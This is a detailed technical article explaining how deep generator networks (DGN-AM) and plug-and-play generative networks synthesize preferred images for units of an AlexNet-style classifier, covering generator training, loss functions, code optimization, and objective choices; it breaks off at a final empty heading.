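# Deep generator networks and plug-and-play generative networks for synthesizing the preferred images of neural network units

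## The task, and why optimizing pixels is not enough

Deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM) and plug-and-play generative networks (PPGN) are methods for making images that strongly activate a chosen unit of a trained image classifier. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced DGN-AM, and much the same team introduced PPGN in 2017. Both are methods of feature visualization, which makes pictures of what the parts of a neural network have learned to detect.

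An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and computes a score for each class on a fixed list through layers of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer below, using weights set during training. The task is to take a trained classifier, keep its weights fixed, pick one unit (such as the output unit for "lawn mower" or an unlabeled unit in a middle layer), and find images that show what raises its activation. Such an image is called a preferred stimulus of the unit, a term from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, 2019).

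### AlexNet and the softmax

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, according to Zeiler and Fergus in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The contest's training set holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nguyen's group worked mostly with CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet that anyone can download and that is slightly less accurate. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that the top five guesses of the CaffeNet copy used there miss the right class for 20.1% of images, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet.

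The network has eight layers. The first five, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional. Each of these layers slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the layer below, so each unit takes input from only a patch of the image, which is tiny in conv1 and larger in later layers. The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below and, indirectly, from the whole image. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each, and fc8 has 1,000, one per ImageNet class.

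The raw output of an fc8 unit is its logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. If aᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. A class can thus gain probability in two ways, through a rise in its own logit or through a fall in the others.

### Why not just look up real images

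The obvious way to find a unit's preferred stimuli, similar to what Hubel and Wiesel did, is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. This works, and the results are real pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) acknowledge in *Feature Visualization* that it even has an advantage over synthesis, because a dataset offers varied examples and shows what activates a unit moderately as well as intensely.

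But one needs a suitable dataset, and someone probing a downloaded network may not know what data it was trained on. There are also so many possible images that many informative ones appear in no dataset. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) raised a more practical difficulty in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*: after finding the top images, one still has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common and which part of each one activated the unit.

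The 2016 paper uses the example of a lawn mower on grass. Suppose the photographs that most activate the "lawn mower" unit all show a mower on a lawn. The grass may raise the activation, or it may be there only because people photograph lawn mowers on lawns. We cannot tell which from the photographs alone. But if a search starts from scratch, changes the image only in ways that raise the unit's activation, and ends with grass in the picture, there is some reason to think that the grass contributes. Nguyen and colleagues got grass in their synthetic mower images, and drew that conclusion more confidently than a photograph would have allowed.

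The grass is stronger evidence of what the unit responds to if the search was free to leave it out. Anything that keeps an image looking natural also tends to add what natural images usually contain, so a generator trained on ImageNet may put a lawn under a mower whether or not the unit responds to lawns. Olah and colleagues raise the same problem with learned priors in general, which give the most photorealistic images but leave it unclear what came from the network under study. A single synthetic image also cannot show how much the grass adds to the activation, or whether a quite different image would activate the unit just as strongly. Painting out the grass and measuring the drop in activation would test its contribution more directly.

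### Climbing the gradient in pixels

Erhan and colleagues treated the search as an optimization problem and named it activation maximization. Write x for the image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. The weights stay fixed, and the aim is to find an x that makes a(x) large. The usual procedure begins with an image of random noise. A forward pass through the network gives a(x). A backward pass, the same backpropagation that trains networks, then gives the gradient: for every pixel, how much a(x) would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Each pixel moves a little in the direction that helps, and the cycle repeats until the activation reaches some threshold or the steps run out:

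xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here t counts the steps and ε is the step size, which people choose by trial.

Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after every step to the average norm (overall magnitude) of their data, since a unit's activation can otherwise grow merely because the pixel values do. They worked with small networks on 28 × 28 handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to the classes of an ImageNet classifier. They started from the average training image and maximized the class logit minus a penalty λ‖x‖², where x is the image's difference from that average.

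They chose the logit over the softmax probability because the search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes, which doesn't help show the class of interest. When they tried the probability, the images were poor. Olah and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the softmax is harder to optimize through. Using the logit also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that maximizing the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the target unit is not guaranteed to end up highest.

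### High scores for meaningless images

Without further constraints, updating the pixels raises the activation but usually produces an unrecognizable image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class probability until the network assigned 99.99% to the target class. Most of the resulting images, which the paper calls fooling images, were unrecognizable. Yet the network gave them higher confidence than it gives a typical photograph it classifies correctly. On the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, its median confidence in its top guess was 60.3%, and 86.7% when the guess was right.

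Optimizing without gradients can also produce unrecognizable images that score highly. In the same paper, an evolutionary algorithm generated images by repeatedly making random variations and keeping those that scored better. After 5,000 generations, the images were patterned but mostly unrecognizable, and they reached a median confidence of 88.11%.

The authors' leading hypothesis is that training teaches a classifier p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, but not p(x), the probability that an image like x would occur at all. CaffeNet's input is 154,587 numbers, three colour values for each of 227 × 227 pixels. In a space of that many dimensions, the region that the classifier assigns to "lawn mower" can be vastly larger than the part of it that photographs of lawn mowers occupy. Nothing steers a search that starts from noise and climbs a(x) toward that part. A classifier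 that also modelled p(x) could lower its confidence for improbable images, but the authors judged the generative models of 2014 too weak for ImageNet and did not test the idea.

Some of the noise may come from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. Olah and colleagues write that passing the gradient back through these layers creates checkerboard patterns in it, and that nobody fully understands the effect.

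Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried to make networks resist fooling images by retraining them with such images as an extra class. When they added 9,000 evolved fooling images to ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not help on handwritten digits. Retraining also produces a different network, so it does not help someone who wants to inspect the original.

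### Hand-designed priors

What remains is to constrain the image. An image prior is any constraint or model that favours natural-looking images during the search. It can enter the update as a penalty R(x), whose gradient the search descends while it climbs the activation:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Or it can enter as an operation r, such as a slight blur, that the search applies to the image at every step:

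xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The second form also admits operations that have no usable derivative. Before DGN-AM, researchers designed such priors by hand. The main ones were these:

- Norm penalties, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, hold down extreme pixel values. In one run for the 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues got the same effect by shrinking the image's departure from the average by 1% at each step. The pictures became more recognizable, at a small cost in mean confidence, to 98.6%.
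- Gaussian blur removes fine-grained noise, and sharp edges along with it. Yosinski and colleagues combined it with other regularizers in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) and got clearer images than earlier work had.
- Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalizing it smooths the image but spares the edges that a blur would destroy.
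- Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after a small displacement.
- Mean-image starts replace the initial noise with an average of real training images, which supplies a rough layout and plausible colours. This is the device behind multifaceted feature visualization, a method for showing several kinds of image that activate the same unit.

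These priors made the pictures far more legible. They left two faults.

One problem is that the images tend to contain scattered pieces of an object instead of a whole one. A search for "bell pepper" fills the picture with shiny green segments, and a search for "ostrich" draws several heads and no body. In the multifaceted paper, Nguyen and colleagues explain that the activation can rise at any step because an ostrich already in the image becomes more vivid or because a new bit of ostrich appears elsewhere, and the gradient mixes the two inseparably. Extra copies can raise the network's confidence, which often dropped slightly when the 2014 team erased repeated elements from some of their evolved images. Concentrating the updates near the centre of the image reduces the repetition but does not guarantee a single object.

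The fragments make it unclear what the network has learned. It may have learned only local cues, such as glossy green skin, in which case the picture is accurate. Or it may have learned what a whole pepper looks like, but a search that adjusts pixels separately cannot assemble one. With hand-designed priors, it was hard to tell which was true.

The other fault is lack of variety. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and found that most led to roughly the same pattern. They welcomed this, since one picture then seemed enough to characterize a unit. But a single picture of an ImageNet class can hide its variety. Bell peppers, for example, come in red, yellow and green, whole and sliced. Even very different starting images do not always help. For one hidden unit in a fully connected layer, searches that began from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at something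 like a yellow dog.

This is only a tendency. On 20 × 20 patches, Erhan and colleagues' searches no longer converged on a single answer, and in the 2014 paper, different starting noise produced visibly different images of the same class. Still, random starts did not reliably produce variety. Starting from mean images worked better, but it requires the training photographs, and someone has to set the number of image groups by hand.

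### From pixels to a code

DGN-AM's search adjusts 4,096 numbers that a second neural network turns into an image, rather than adjusting 154,587 pixel values independently. Changing one of the 4,096 numbers alters many pixels together, in ways the second network learned from photographs.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into something close to the input. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstructions are good. A denoising autoencoder is trained to restore the clean input from a corrupted version, so simply copying what it receives would not work.

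Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, also pairs two networks. A generator produces images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is a real photograph or a generated one. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies, which pushes the generated images towards realism.

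In the notation of DGN-AM, Φ is the target network, the frozen classifier that contains the unit of interest. E is the encoder, which is CaffeNet cut off after some layer, by default fc6, and so needs no training here. G is the generator, which is trained to turn codes back into images so that G(E(x)) ≈ x for an image x. The code is h, a list of 4,096 numbers in the default case, and G(h) is the image it produces. (Nguyen and colleagues wrote y for the code in 2016 and h in later work.) The optimization changes only h, to maximize the activation of the chosen unit in Φ when the input is G(h).

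The first step is to train a generator, G. DGN-AM then optimizes G's input, h, to produce a single preferred image for one unit. To produce varied images, PPGN adds a learned prior on h and noise at each step, which requires choosing among several versions of the method and setting the step sizes. The same G can also be used with other target networks. The last step is to interpret the images and test how much of their content came from the generator.

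## Training a generator to turn AlexNet features back into images

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained networks to invert AlexNet by reconstructing an image from its AlexNet features. They proposed a new class of loss functions for networks that generate images, and inverting AlexNet was a main application, partly to see which information its features preserve. They also published the trained networks, which Nguyen and colleagues used as the generators of DGN-AM. For PPGN, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues trained new generators by nearly the same procedure, described in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016 preprint, published in 2017). Dosovitskiy is an author of all three papers.

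### One step of training

With the encoder E frozen, a training step works like this:

1. E takes x, a 227 × 227 crop of an ImageNet photograph, and computes its code h = E(x). The code consists of the fc6 activations after rectification, which replaces negative values with zero, so none of its 4,096 numbers is negative.
2. G turns the code into an image, G(h).
3. Three error terms, or losses, measure how far G(h) falls short of x.
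4. Backpropagation gives the gradient of their weighted sum, and G's weights move slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Training G requires no class labels because each photograph is its own target. Labels affect G only through CaffeNet, which was trained on them earlier.

The weighted sum is

L = λ_img L_img + λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv

and most of the work in the paper went into showing why one needs more than the first term.

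### Pixel error and the blur it causes

The obvious loss is the squared difference between the two images, summed over pixels and over the training images i:

L_img = Σᵢ ‖G(hᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Training G on this loss alone produces blurry images. An fc6 code does not record the exact position of each blade of grass or strand of fur, so many slightly different photographs could have produced nearly the same code. G outputs only one image per code, and the image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the candidates. Because fine textures are in slightly different places in each candidate, averaging blurs them.

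Dosovitskiy and Brox use zebra stripes to show that an image with a lower pixel error can look worse. If a pattern of black and white stripes is shifted by one stripe, it looks the same to us, but every pixel is wrong by the full difference between black and white. A plain gray image has half the error because each pixel is wrong by only half that difference.

### Feature error

The second loss compares the images after both have passed through part of a trained network. Write F(x) for the features of x at pool5, the output of CaffeNet's fifth convolutional layer after a pooling step that keeps the largest of neighbouring values. Then

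L_feat = Σᵢ ‖F(G(hᵢ)) − F(xᵢ)‖²

Dosovitskiy and Brox call the network that computes F the comparator. Its features change little when a texture shifts by a few pixels but change a lot when edges or textures disappear, so this loss penalizes blur more than small errors in the position of details.

They did not test on people whether such distances match human perception. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) later did, using a new dataset of human judgments of image similarity. Distances between deep features matched these judgments much better than traditional measures did. This held for AlexNet and two other architectures, and even for networks trained without labels.

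Matching features alone is not enough, because each photograph shares its features with many unnatural images. G can therefore lower L_feat by producing images full of high-frequency noise. A search over pixels can find fooling images for the same reason.

### Adversarial loss

To rule out the noise, Dosovitskiy and Brox added a discriminator, D, whose output is its estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that an image is a real photograph. G's adversarial loss is

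L_adv = −Σᵢ log D(G(hᵢ))

which is small when D rates the generated images as probably real. D has its own loss,

L_discr = −Σᵢ [log D(xᵢ) + log(1 − D(G(hᵢ)))]

which is small when D gives photographs a value near 1 and generated images a value near 0. An artifact that D has learned to recognize becomes costly for G, so in effect D is a learned image prior.

With only the pixel and adversarial losses, the images were sharp but showed objects that were not in the original photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both losses. The feature loss keeps the image's content close to that of the original.

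The pixel error adds little to the quality of the result when the other two losses are used. Dosovitskiy and Brox kept it because adversarial training is unstable, and a small pixel term made the settings much easier to tune. When they dropped it, the reconstructions looked very similar except for artifacts at the border and sometimes inside the image, as their supplement shows.

The loss weights were λ_img = 2 × 10⁻⁶, λ_feat = 0.01 and λ_adv = 100. The pixel and feature losses are sums over many positions in the image, so they need much smaller weights to bring the three terms to comparable sizes.

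### The layers of G and D

Nguyen and colleagues describe G as having nine upconvolutional and three fully connected layers. An upconvolutional layer enlarges its input and then applies learned filters, roughly the reverse of a convolutional layer with pooling. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's more detailed listing, only six of the nine layers enlarge their input, and the other three are ordinary convolutions that add capacity.

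The code first passes through the three fully connected layers, each with 4,096 units. The network then rearranges the 4,096 numbers into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 numbers at each position. Each of the six enlarging layers doubles the grid's height and width, bringing it to 256 × 256, a little larger than CaffeNet's input. The final layer outputs three numbers at each position, one per colour. Between layers, G leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.3.

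In this layout, a single entry of the code h can affect the whole image, because every position in the first 4 × 4 grid depends on all 4,096 entries and each position expands into a large patch of the image.

The 2016 discriminator, D, has five convolutional layers, followed by an average over all positions and two fully connected layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the averaging to make D analyze the local statistics of images, but it also discards most of the information about where things are. D can therefore penalize an unnatural texture, but it probably can do little to penalize a dog with its head in the wrong place, so a sensible arrangement of parts has to come mainly from the code and the other two losses. The PPGN discriminator is closer to AlexNet, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

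### The training recipe

The supplement to *Plug & Play Generative Networks* gives the recipe, most of which follows Dosovitskiy and Brox. The optimizer is Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight using running averages of its past gradients. The initial learning rate is 0.0002, and each update uses a batch of 64 images. Training lasts a million updates, or about fifty passes through ImageNet. (Dosovitskiy and Brox trained for between half a million and a million.)

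The delicate part is keeping G and D in balance. If D separates real from generated images almost perfectly, it may be overfitting, and if G gets too far ahead, D's output stops being informative. The recipe monitors the ratio

r = L_discr / L_adv

and pauses the training of D when r falls below 0.1, and of G when r rises above 10. Dosovitskiy and Brox had only the rule for D.

For example, if D cannot tell the images apart and outputs 0.5 for everything, L_discr is 1.39 per image, L_adv is 0.69, r is 2, and both networks train. If D gives photographs 0.99 and generated images 0.01, r drops to about 0.004, and D's training pauses while G keeps training. If D gives photographs 0.5 and generated images 0.9, r is about 28, and G's training pauses.

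The PPGN group also tried batch normalization, a common way to stabilize such training by rescaling activations within each batch, but found it did not help further. They had not tried every other stabilizing technique known at the time, and thought some might improve the results.

### How much of the image comes back

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained separate generators for the features of conv5, fc6, fc7 and fc8 and tested them on ImageNet's validation photographs. They measured the distance between each photograph and its reconstruction, in both pixels and features, as a percentage of the average distance between two different test images. At an error of 100%, the reconstruction is no closer to the photograph than a random test image would be on average.

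They compared their method with two older ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi had searched directly for pixels whose features match the given ones, with a simple hand-designed prior such as total variation. Dosovitskiy and Brox themselves had earlier trained a decoder on pixel error alone. Each cell gives the pixel error and then the feature error, in percent:

| Method | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
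| Search in pixels (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Earlier decoder, pixel error only | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| New decoder, pixel error only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| New decoder, all three losses | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

Other methods score better than the new one on each measure. The pixel search matches the features far better, but its fc6 images are almost as far from the original as a random photograph and do not look natural. Decoders trained on pixel error alone get closer in pixels, but their images are blurry, and at fc6 the features of those images match poorly (79% error). G, trained with all three losses, does fairly well on both measures, and the main argument for it is how its images look. According to the paper, conv5 reconstructions are nearly perfect, and those from the fully connected layers keep the colours,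 the main features and the positions of large objects. Some simple objects and landscapes are reconstructed almost perfectly even from fc8.

Three further checks bear on whether G would suit a search:

- Re-encoding. They encoded a reconstruction, decoded it again, and repeated the cycle. The images began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds. With the decoder that had trained only on pixel error, they drifted away quickly. So G's images mostly keep the features that produced them.
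- Interpolation. They moved in a straight line from one photograph's code to another's, and the objects warped smoothly into each other. A gradient search depends on this sort of behaviour, since it needs small changes in h to produce gradual changes in the image.
- Nearest neighbours. They looked up the training photographs closest to several validation images. In most cases the reconstruction reflected the validation image better than any of these neighbours did, which suggests that G does more than retrieve pictures it has memorized.

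### Which losses and features matter

The PPGN group repeated the comparison of losses in their own setup. They started with four losses, the three above and a further feature error at fc6, ‖E(G(h)) − h‖². They then trained generators with different combinations of these losses, fed them the codes of real photographs, and looked at the images they produced.

Without the adversarial loss, the images were blurrier. Computing the feature error at pool5 gave better images than computing it at fc6 or at both layers. The group's explanation is that an fc6 loss encourages G to match a photograph's abstract, high-level statistics instead of its low-level ones. The best generator therefore used the same losses as Dosovitskiy and Brox, and it was trained without the noise that some PPGN variants add.

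Dosovitskiy and Brox had also found that conv5 features usually worked best. They tried other comparators, including fc6, a network with AlexNet's design trained on unlabeled video, and an AlexNet with random weights. These all preserved the key features of the image, but less well than conv5. Features from the discriminator did not give satisfactory results.

When Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the adversarial loss, they got noise, whereas the PPGN group got blur. The PPGN version without that loss still had the fc6 error, and the balance between the remaining terms may have been different, but *Plug & Play Generative Networks* does not discuss the discrepancy.

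All these comparisons of losses were made by eye. For the PPGN ablation, Nguyen and colleagues report neither error figures nor ratings by independent viewers. I doubt the main choices are wrong, because the difference between sharp and blurry images is easy to see and two papers agree on pool5. The test also used codes of real photographs. A search for a preferred stimulus produces new codes, and a generator that reconstructs photographs well may not make good images from them.

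### Why fc6 and not a lower layer

The two lead to different choices of layer. Lower layers keep more detail, and images are reconstructed more accurately from them. In the table, the pixel error falls from 61% at fc7 to 55% at fc6 and 43% at conv5. Based on reconstruction error alone, a convolutional layer would be the best choice.

In the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for conv3, conv5, fc6 and fc7 by using each to search for images that activate CaffeNet's units. For each generator, they tried a random sample of search settings and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. Codes from the two convolutional layers typically produced highly repeated fragments, much as searching directly in pixels does. Codes from fc6 and fc7 produced much more coherent pictures, and those from fc6 looked best, so the researchers made fc6 the default.

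They offer two explanations for the reversal, which could both be true.

Each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region of the image. When the code comes from a photograph, the regions already agree with each other, and G only has to fill in the pixels. When a search builds the code from scratch, it has to adjust each region separately, and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Each number in an fc6 code draws on the whole image, and these codes represent things like the number, size and position of objects. The search can therefore change all the pixels together towards one layout.

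The other explanation is that convolutional codes are much longer and so harder to optimize. In CaffeNet, conv3 outputs 64,896 numbers and pool5 outputs 9,216, compared with 4,096 at fc6.

The researchers did not test these explanations against each other in the paper. The second looks weaker for conv5, whose generator takes the pool5 output as its code, because that code is just over twice as long as fc6's and still gave fragments. Neither explains why fc6 worked better than fc7, which has the same number of units and also receives input from the whole image. The researchers again compared the results by eye, and they chose the settings for each layer themselves.

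### Why G is not a full generative model

A generative model of images specifies, at least implicitly, how probable different images are, and usually offers a way to draw samples. With a code h, one can write the probability of an image x as

p(x) = ∫ p(h) p(x|h) dh

where p(h) is how probable each code is and p(x|h) is how probable each image is given the code. G covers the second factor, in the simplest possible way, since it maps each code to exactly one image. It has nothing to offer for the first. During training it received only codes that E had computed from photographs, and no part of the loss described how those codes are distributed among all possible lists of 4,096 numbers.

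Other methods fix this distribution in advance. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the generator's input is random noise from a known distribution, so drawing new noise gives a new sample. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that pulls the codes of the training images towards a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. Dosovitskiy and Brox built one with the same decoder design and the same three losses. When they decoded codes drawn from the Gaussian, they got sharp images with realistic textures but little global structure.

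The inversion networks have no such penalty. Their training also added no noise to the codes, though noise could have supplied the missing information less directly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the networks close to generative models but not true ones, since they have no natural way to sample and no implicit density over images.

G also cannot produce more than one image for a given code. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding it random noise along with the features, but the losses would not make G use the noise, because the training data contain only one image for each code. Different images therefore have to come from different codes, and the person running the search has to add a rule for which codes to allow.

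## Optimizing the generator's code to activate one unit

DGN-AM penalizes large codes and keeps each entry of the code within fixed limits. Otherwise, it uses the same gradient ascent as earlier methods that searched over pixels, but applies it to the code.

### One step of the search

The weights of G and of the target network Φ stay fixed. The search starts from a random code h and repeats these steps:

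1. G turns h into an image, G(h).
2. Φ processes the image up to the layer that contains the chosen unit, which gives the activation a(G(h)).
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit down to the image. At this point there is one number for each pixel value, just as in a pixel search.
4. Backpropagation continues through G to the code. This gives 4,096 numbers, one for each entry of h, which measure how much the activation would change if that entry rose slightly.
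5. The code moves a small distance along this gradient and shrinks a little because of the penalty. Any entry that has left its limits goes back to the nearest one.

When the search ends, G(h) is the preferred image. The encoder E takes no part in the loop.

Steps 3 and 4 are an application of the chain rule. If xₖ is the k-th pixel value of the image G(h), then

∂a/∂hⱼ = Σₖ (∂a/∂xₖ)(∂xₖ/∂hⱼ)

The first factor, from Φ, measures how much the unit's activation depends on each pixel. The second, from G, measures how much each pixel depends on the code h. If a speckle of noise would raise the activation, a pixel search can add it at the next step, but DGN-AM can add it only if some change in h makes G produce it. G's adversarial training discouraged such noise.

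The same loop can serve other goals, such as reconstructing images from network features. *Inverting CNN (iCNN)*, a software package for this task, also starts from random values for the generator's input. It reduces the error between the features of the generated image and a given set of features, rather than raising one activation, and sends that error back through both networks.

### The penalty and the limits

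Nguyen and colleagues wrote the 2016 objective as

h* = argmax [ a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ], with λ = 0.005

where ‖h‖ is the length of the code, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* restates the method a year later as an update rule:

hₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)hₜ + ε ∂log p(y = c | hₜ)/∂hₜ

Here p(y = c | h) is the probability that the target network gives to class c for the image G(h), and ε is the step size.

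The 2016 formula and the 2017 rule describe different penalties. In the 2016 formula, the gradient of λ‖h‖ is λh/‖h‖, which always has length λ, so the pull towards zero is equally strong for short and long codes. The 2017 rule multiplies h by 1 − λ, which subtracts λh, the gradient of the squared penalty (λ/2)‖h‖², so the pull grows with the length of the code. With λ = 0.005 and the code (3, 4), whose length is 5, the 2016 formula gives a pull of (0.003, 0.004) and the 2017 rule gives (0.015, 0.02), which is five times as strong. For a code of length 100, it would be 100 times as strong.

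Penalizing the squared norm shrinks h at every step. This amounts to assuming that codes follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, since the log of that distribution's density falls with ‖h‖². The 2016 paper calls its penalty L₂ regularization, which usually refers to the squared norm, so the printed formula may be missing the square.

Nguyen and colleagues also restricted the search by clipping each of the code's 4,096 entries to [0, 3σ], where σ is that entry's standard deviation over validation photographs run through E. Zero is the natural lower limit because G never received a negative entry in training. The upper limit keeps entries from growing much larger than those that photographs produce.

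The upper limit is slightly ambiguous because the text describes σ as one standard deviation around the mean activation. For an entry with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the limit would be 9 if measured from zero, as in the formula, or 11 if measured from the mean.

Nguyen and colleagues report that clipping substantially improved the images, and they describe it as a primitive prior on the code. It is primitive because it limits each entry separately, so a code can stay within all 4,096 limits and still combine features that never occur together in a photograph.

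### A worked update

A toy example with two numbers in the code and three pixels shows how these parts interact. Let the generator be

G(h) = (h₁, h₁ + h₂, 2h₂)

and let the unit compute a(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃. Set the limits of both entries to 0 and 3, the step size to 0.2 and λ to 0.005, and use the 2017 form of the penalty but maximize the activation itself.

Start from h = (2, 0.1). The image is (2, 2.1, 0.2) and the activation is 4 + 2.1 − 0.2 = 5.9. The gradient at the pixels is (2, 1, −1). To carry it back to the code, multiply each pixel's gradient by that pixel's dependence on the entry, and add up:

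- for h₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 3
- for h₂: 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1

The update is then

- h₁: 0.995 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.59
- h₂: 0.995 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.1005, which clipping raises to 0

The new image is (2.59, 2.59, 0) and the activation is 7.77. A pixel search with the same step size would have added 0.4 to the first pixel and 0.2 to the second. In the code search, both pixels depend on h₁, so they rise together, by 0.59 and 0.49.

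At the next step, h₁ would reach about 3.18, but clipping limits it to 3. The activation is now 9, and the code stays at (3, 0).

The example suggests why such a weak penalty needs clipping as well. Without clipping, h₁ would grow under the shrinking rule until the 0.5% loss per step equalled the gain of 0.6, which happens at 120, forty times the upper limit. Under the unsquared penalty it would never stop growing, because the pull towards zero stays at 0.005 while the gradient has a length of about 3.2. A real network is not linear, so its gradient changes from step to step and the search may find a peak inside the limits.

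### Logit, probability or log probability

For an output unit, there are three quantities that the search could maximize: the logit aᵢ, the softmax probability pᵢ, or log pᵢ. Write gⱼ for the gradient of class j's logit with respect to the code. The gradients are then

| Quantity to maximize | Gradient | Lowers rival classes? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, aᵢ | gᵢ | No |
| Softmax probability, pᵢ | pᵢ (gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ) | Yes |
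| Log softmax, log pᵢ | gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ | Yes |

The gradient of the log softmax is the gradient of the target's logit minus the sum of every class's logit gradient weighted by its current probability, so the most probable rival has the most influence among the rivals. Suppose that only two classes matter, the target with a probability of 0.1 and a rival with 0.9, and that raising one entry of the code by one unit adds 2 to the target's logit and 3 to the rival's. A search that maximizes the target's logit raises the entry. A search that maximizes the log softmax lowers it, since the gradient is 2 − (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3) = −0.9, which is negative because raising the entry increases the rival's logit more.

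The gradient of the softmax probability pᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ multiplied by pᵢ. The target class usually has a tiny probability at the start, so the search hardly moves. If all 1,000 classes are equally likely, the gradient of pᵢ is a thousandth as long as that of log pᵢ, and if the target's probability is one in a million, it is a millionth as long.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* suggests that step length may explain why earlier researchers got poor images from the softmax. Simonyan and colleagues thought the images were poor because the softmax can be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. But the log softmax can be raised the same way, and the PPGN group found that it worked well. At any given code, the gradients of the softmax probability pᵢ and of log pᵢ point in the same direction, so only the length of the steps can explain a difference between their results.

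The 2016 experiments mostly used the logit. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the softmax probability, to see whether it would separate classes whose preferred images looked nearly the same. It produced distinct patterns for Indian and African elephants, but they called the result preliminary and did not publish the images. The 2017 update rule uses the log softmax, so it differs from the original method in its objective as well as its penalty. The main argument for the change is theoretical, since treating the search as sampling from a probability distribution gives the term log p(y = c | h).

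The best objective depends on what one wants to know. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues favour the log softmax or the softmax because they want selective images, which activate the target unit more than any other unit in its layer. (For a hidden unit, they take the softmax over the activations in that unit's layer.) A selective image shows what distinguishes an Indian elephant from an African one, but it may leave out the gray skin and trunk that raise the activation of both units. The logit is a more direct choice for finding what raises one unit's activation. Maximizing it can also keep changing the image after the target class has the highest probability, whereas the gradient of the log softmax approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

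### Choosing the settings by eye

The search needs a penalty weight λ, a number of steps and a step size. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of the three and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They chose λ = 0.005 this way and refer readers to their released source code for the other values. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* describes the method in words: a small number of steps, a shrinking step size, and decay on the code, all carefully tuned for image quality.

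They could not base this choice on activation, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was. They report no figures for this and do not explain how they rated recognizability, but the finding is consistent with earlier experience with fooling images. A user therefore cannot rely on activation to judge which of two images is easier to interpret, or when to stop optimizing. Someone has to look at the images and decide, and that person's taste may bias conclusions about how much the images reveal about the network.

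The published images are not necessarily the strongest stimuli the search could find, because the group chose settings for how natural the results looked. A longer search might have reached higher activations but produced worse-looking images.

The PPGN group later reproduced DGN-AM without the decay, keeping the step size constant, adding an almost imperceptible amount of noise and letting the search run indefinitely. The resulting images were similar to those in the 2016 paper but slightly worse. The decay therefore does not seem essential, but because several settings changed at once, it is unclear which of them made the original images better.

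Tuning by eye continued after DGN-AM. In the instructions for its PPGN code, *Plug and Play Generative Networks*, Evolving AI Lab tells users who bring their own target network to sweep over the step sizes and look for the best images.

### Different starts, similar pictures

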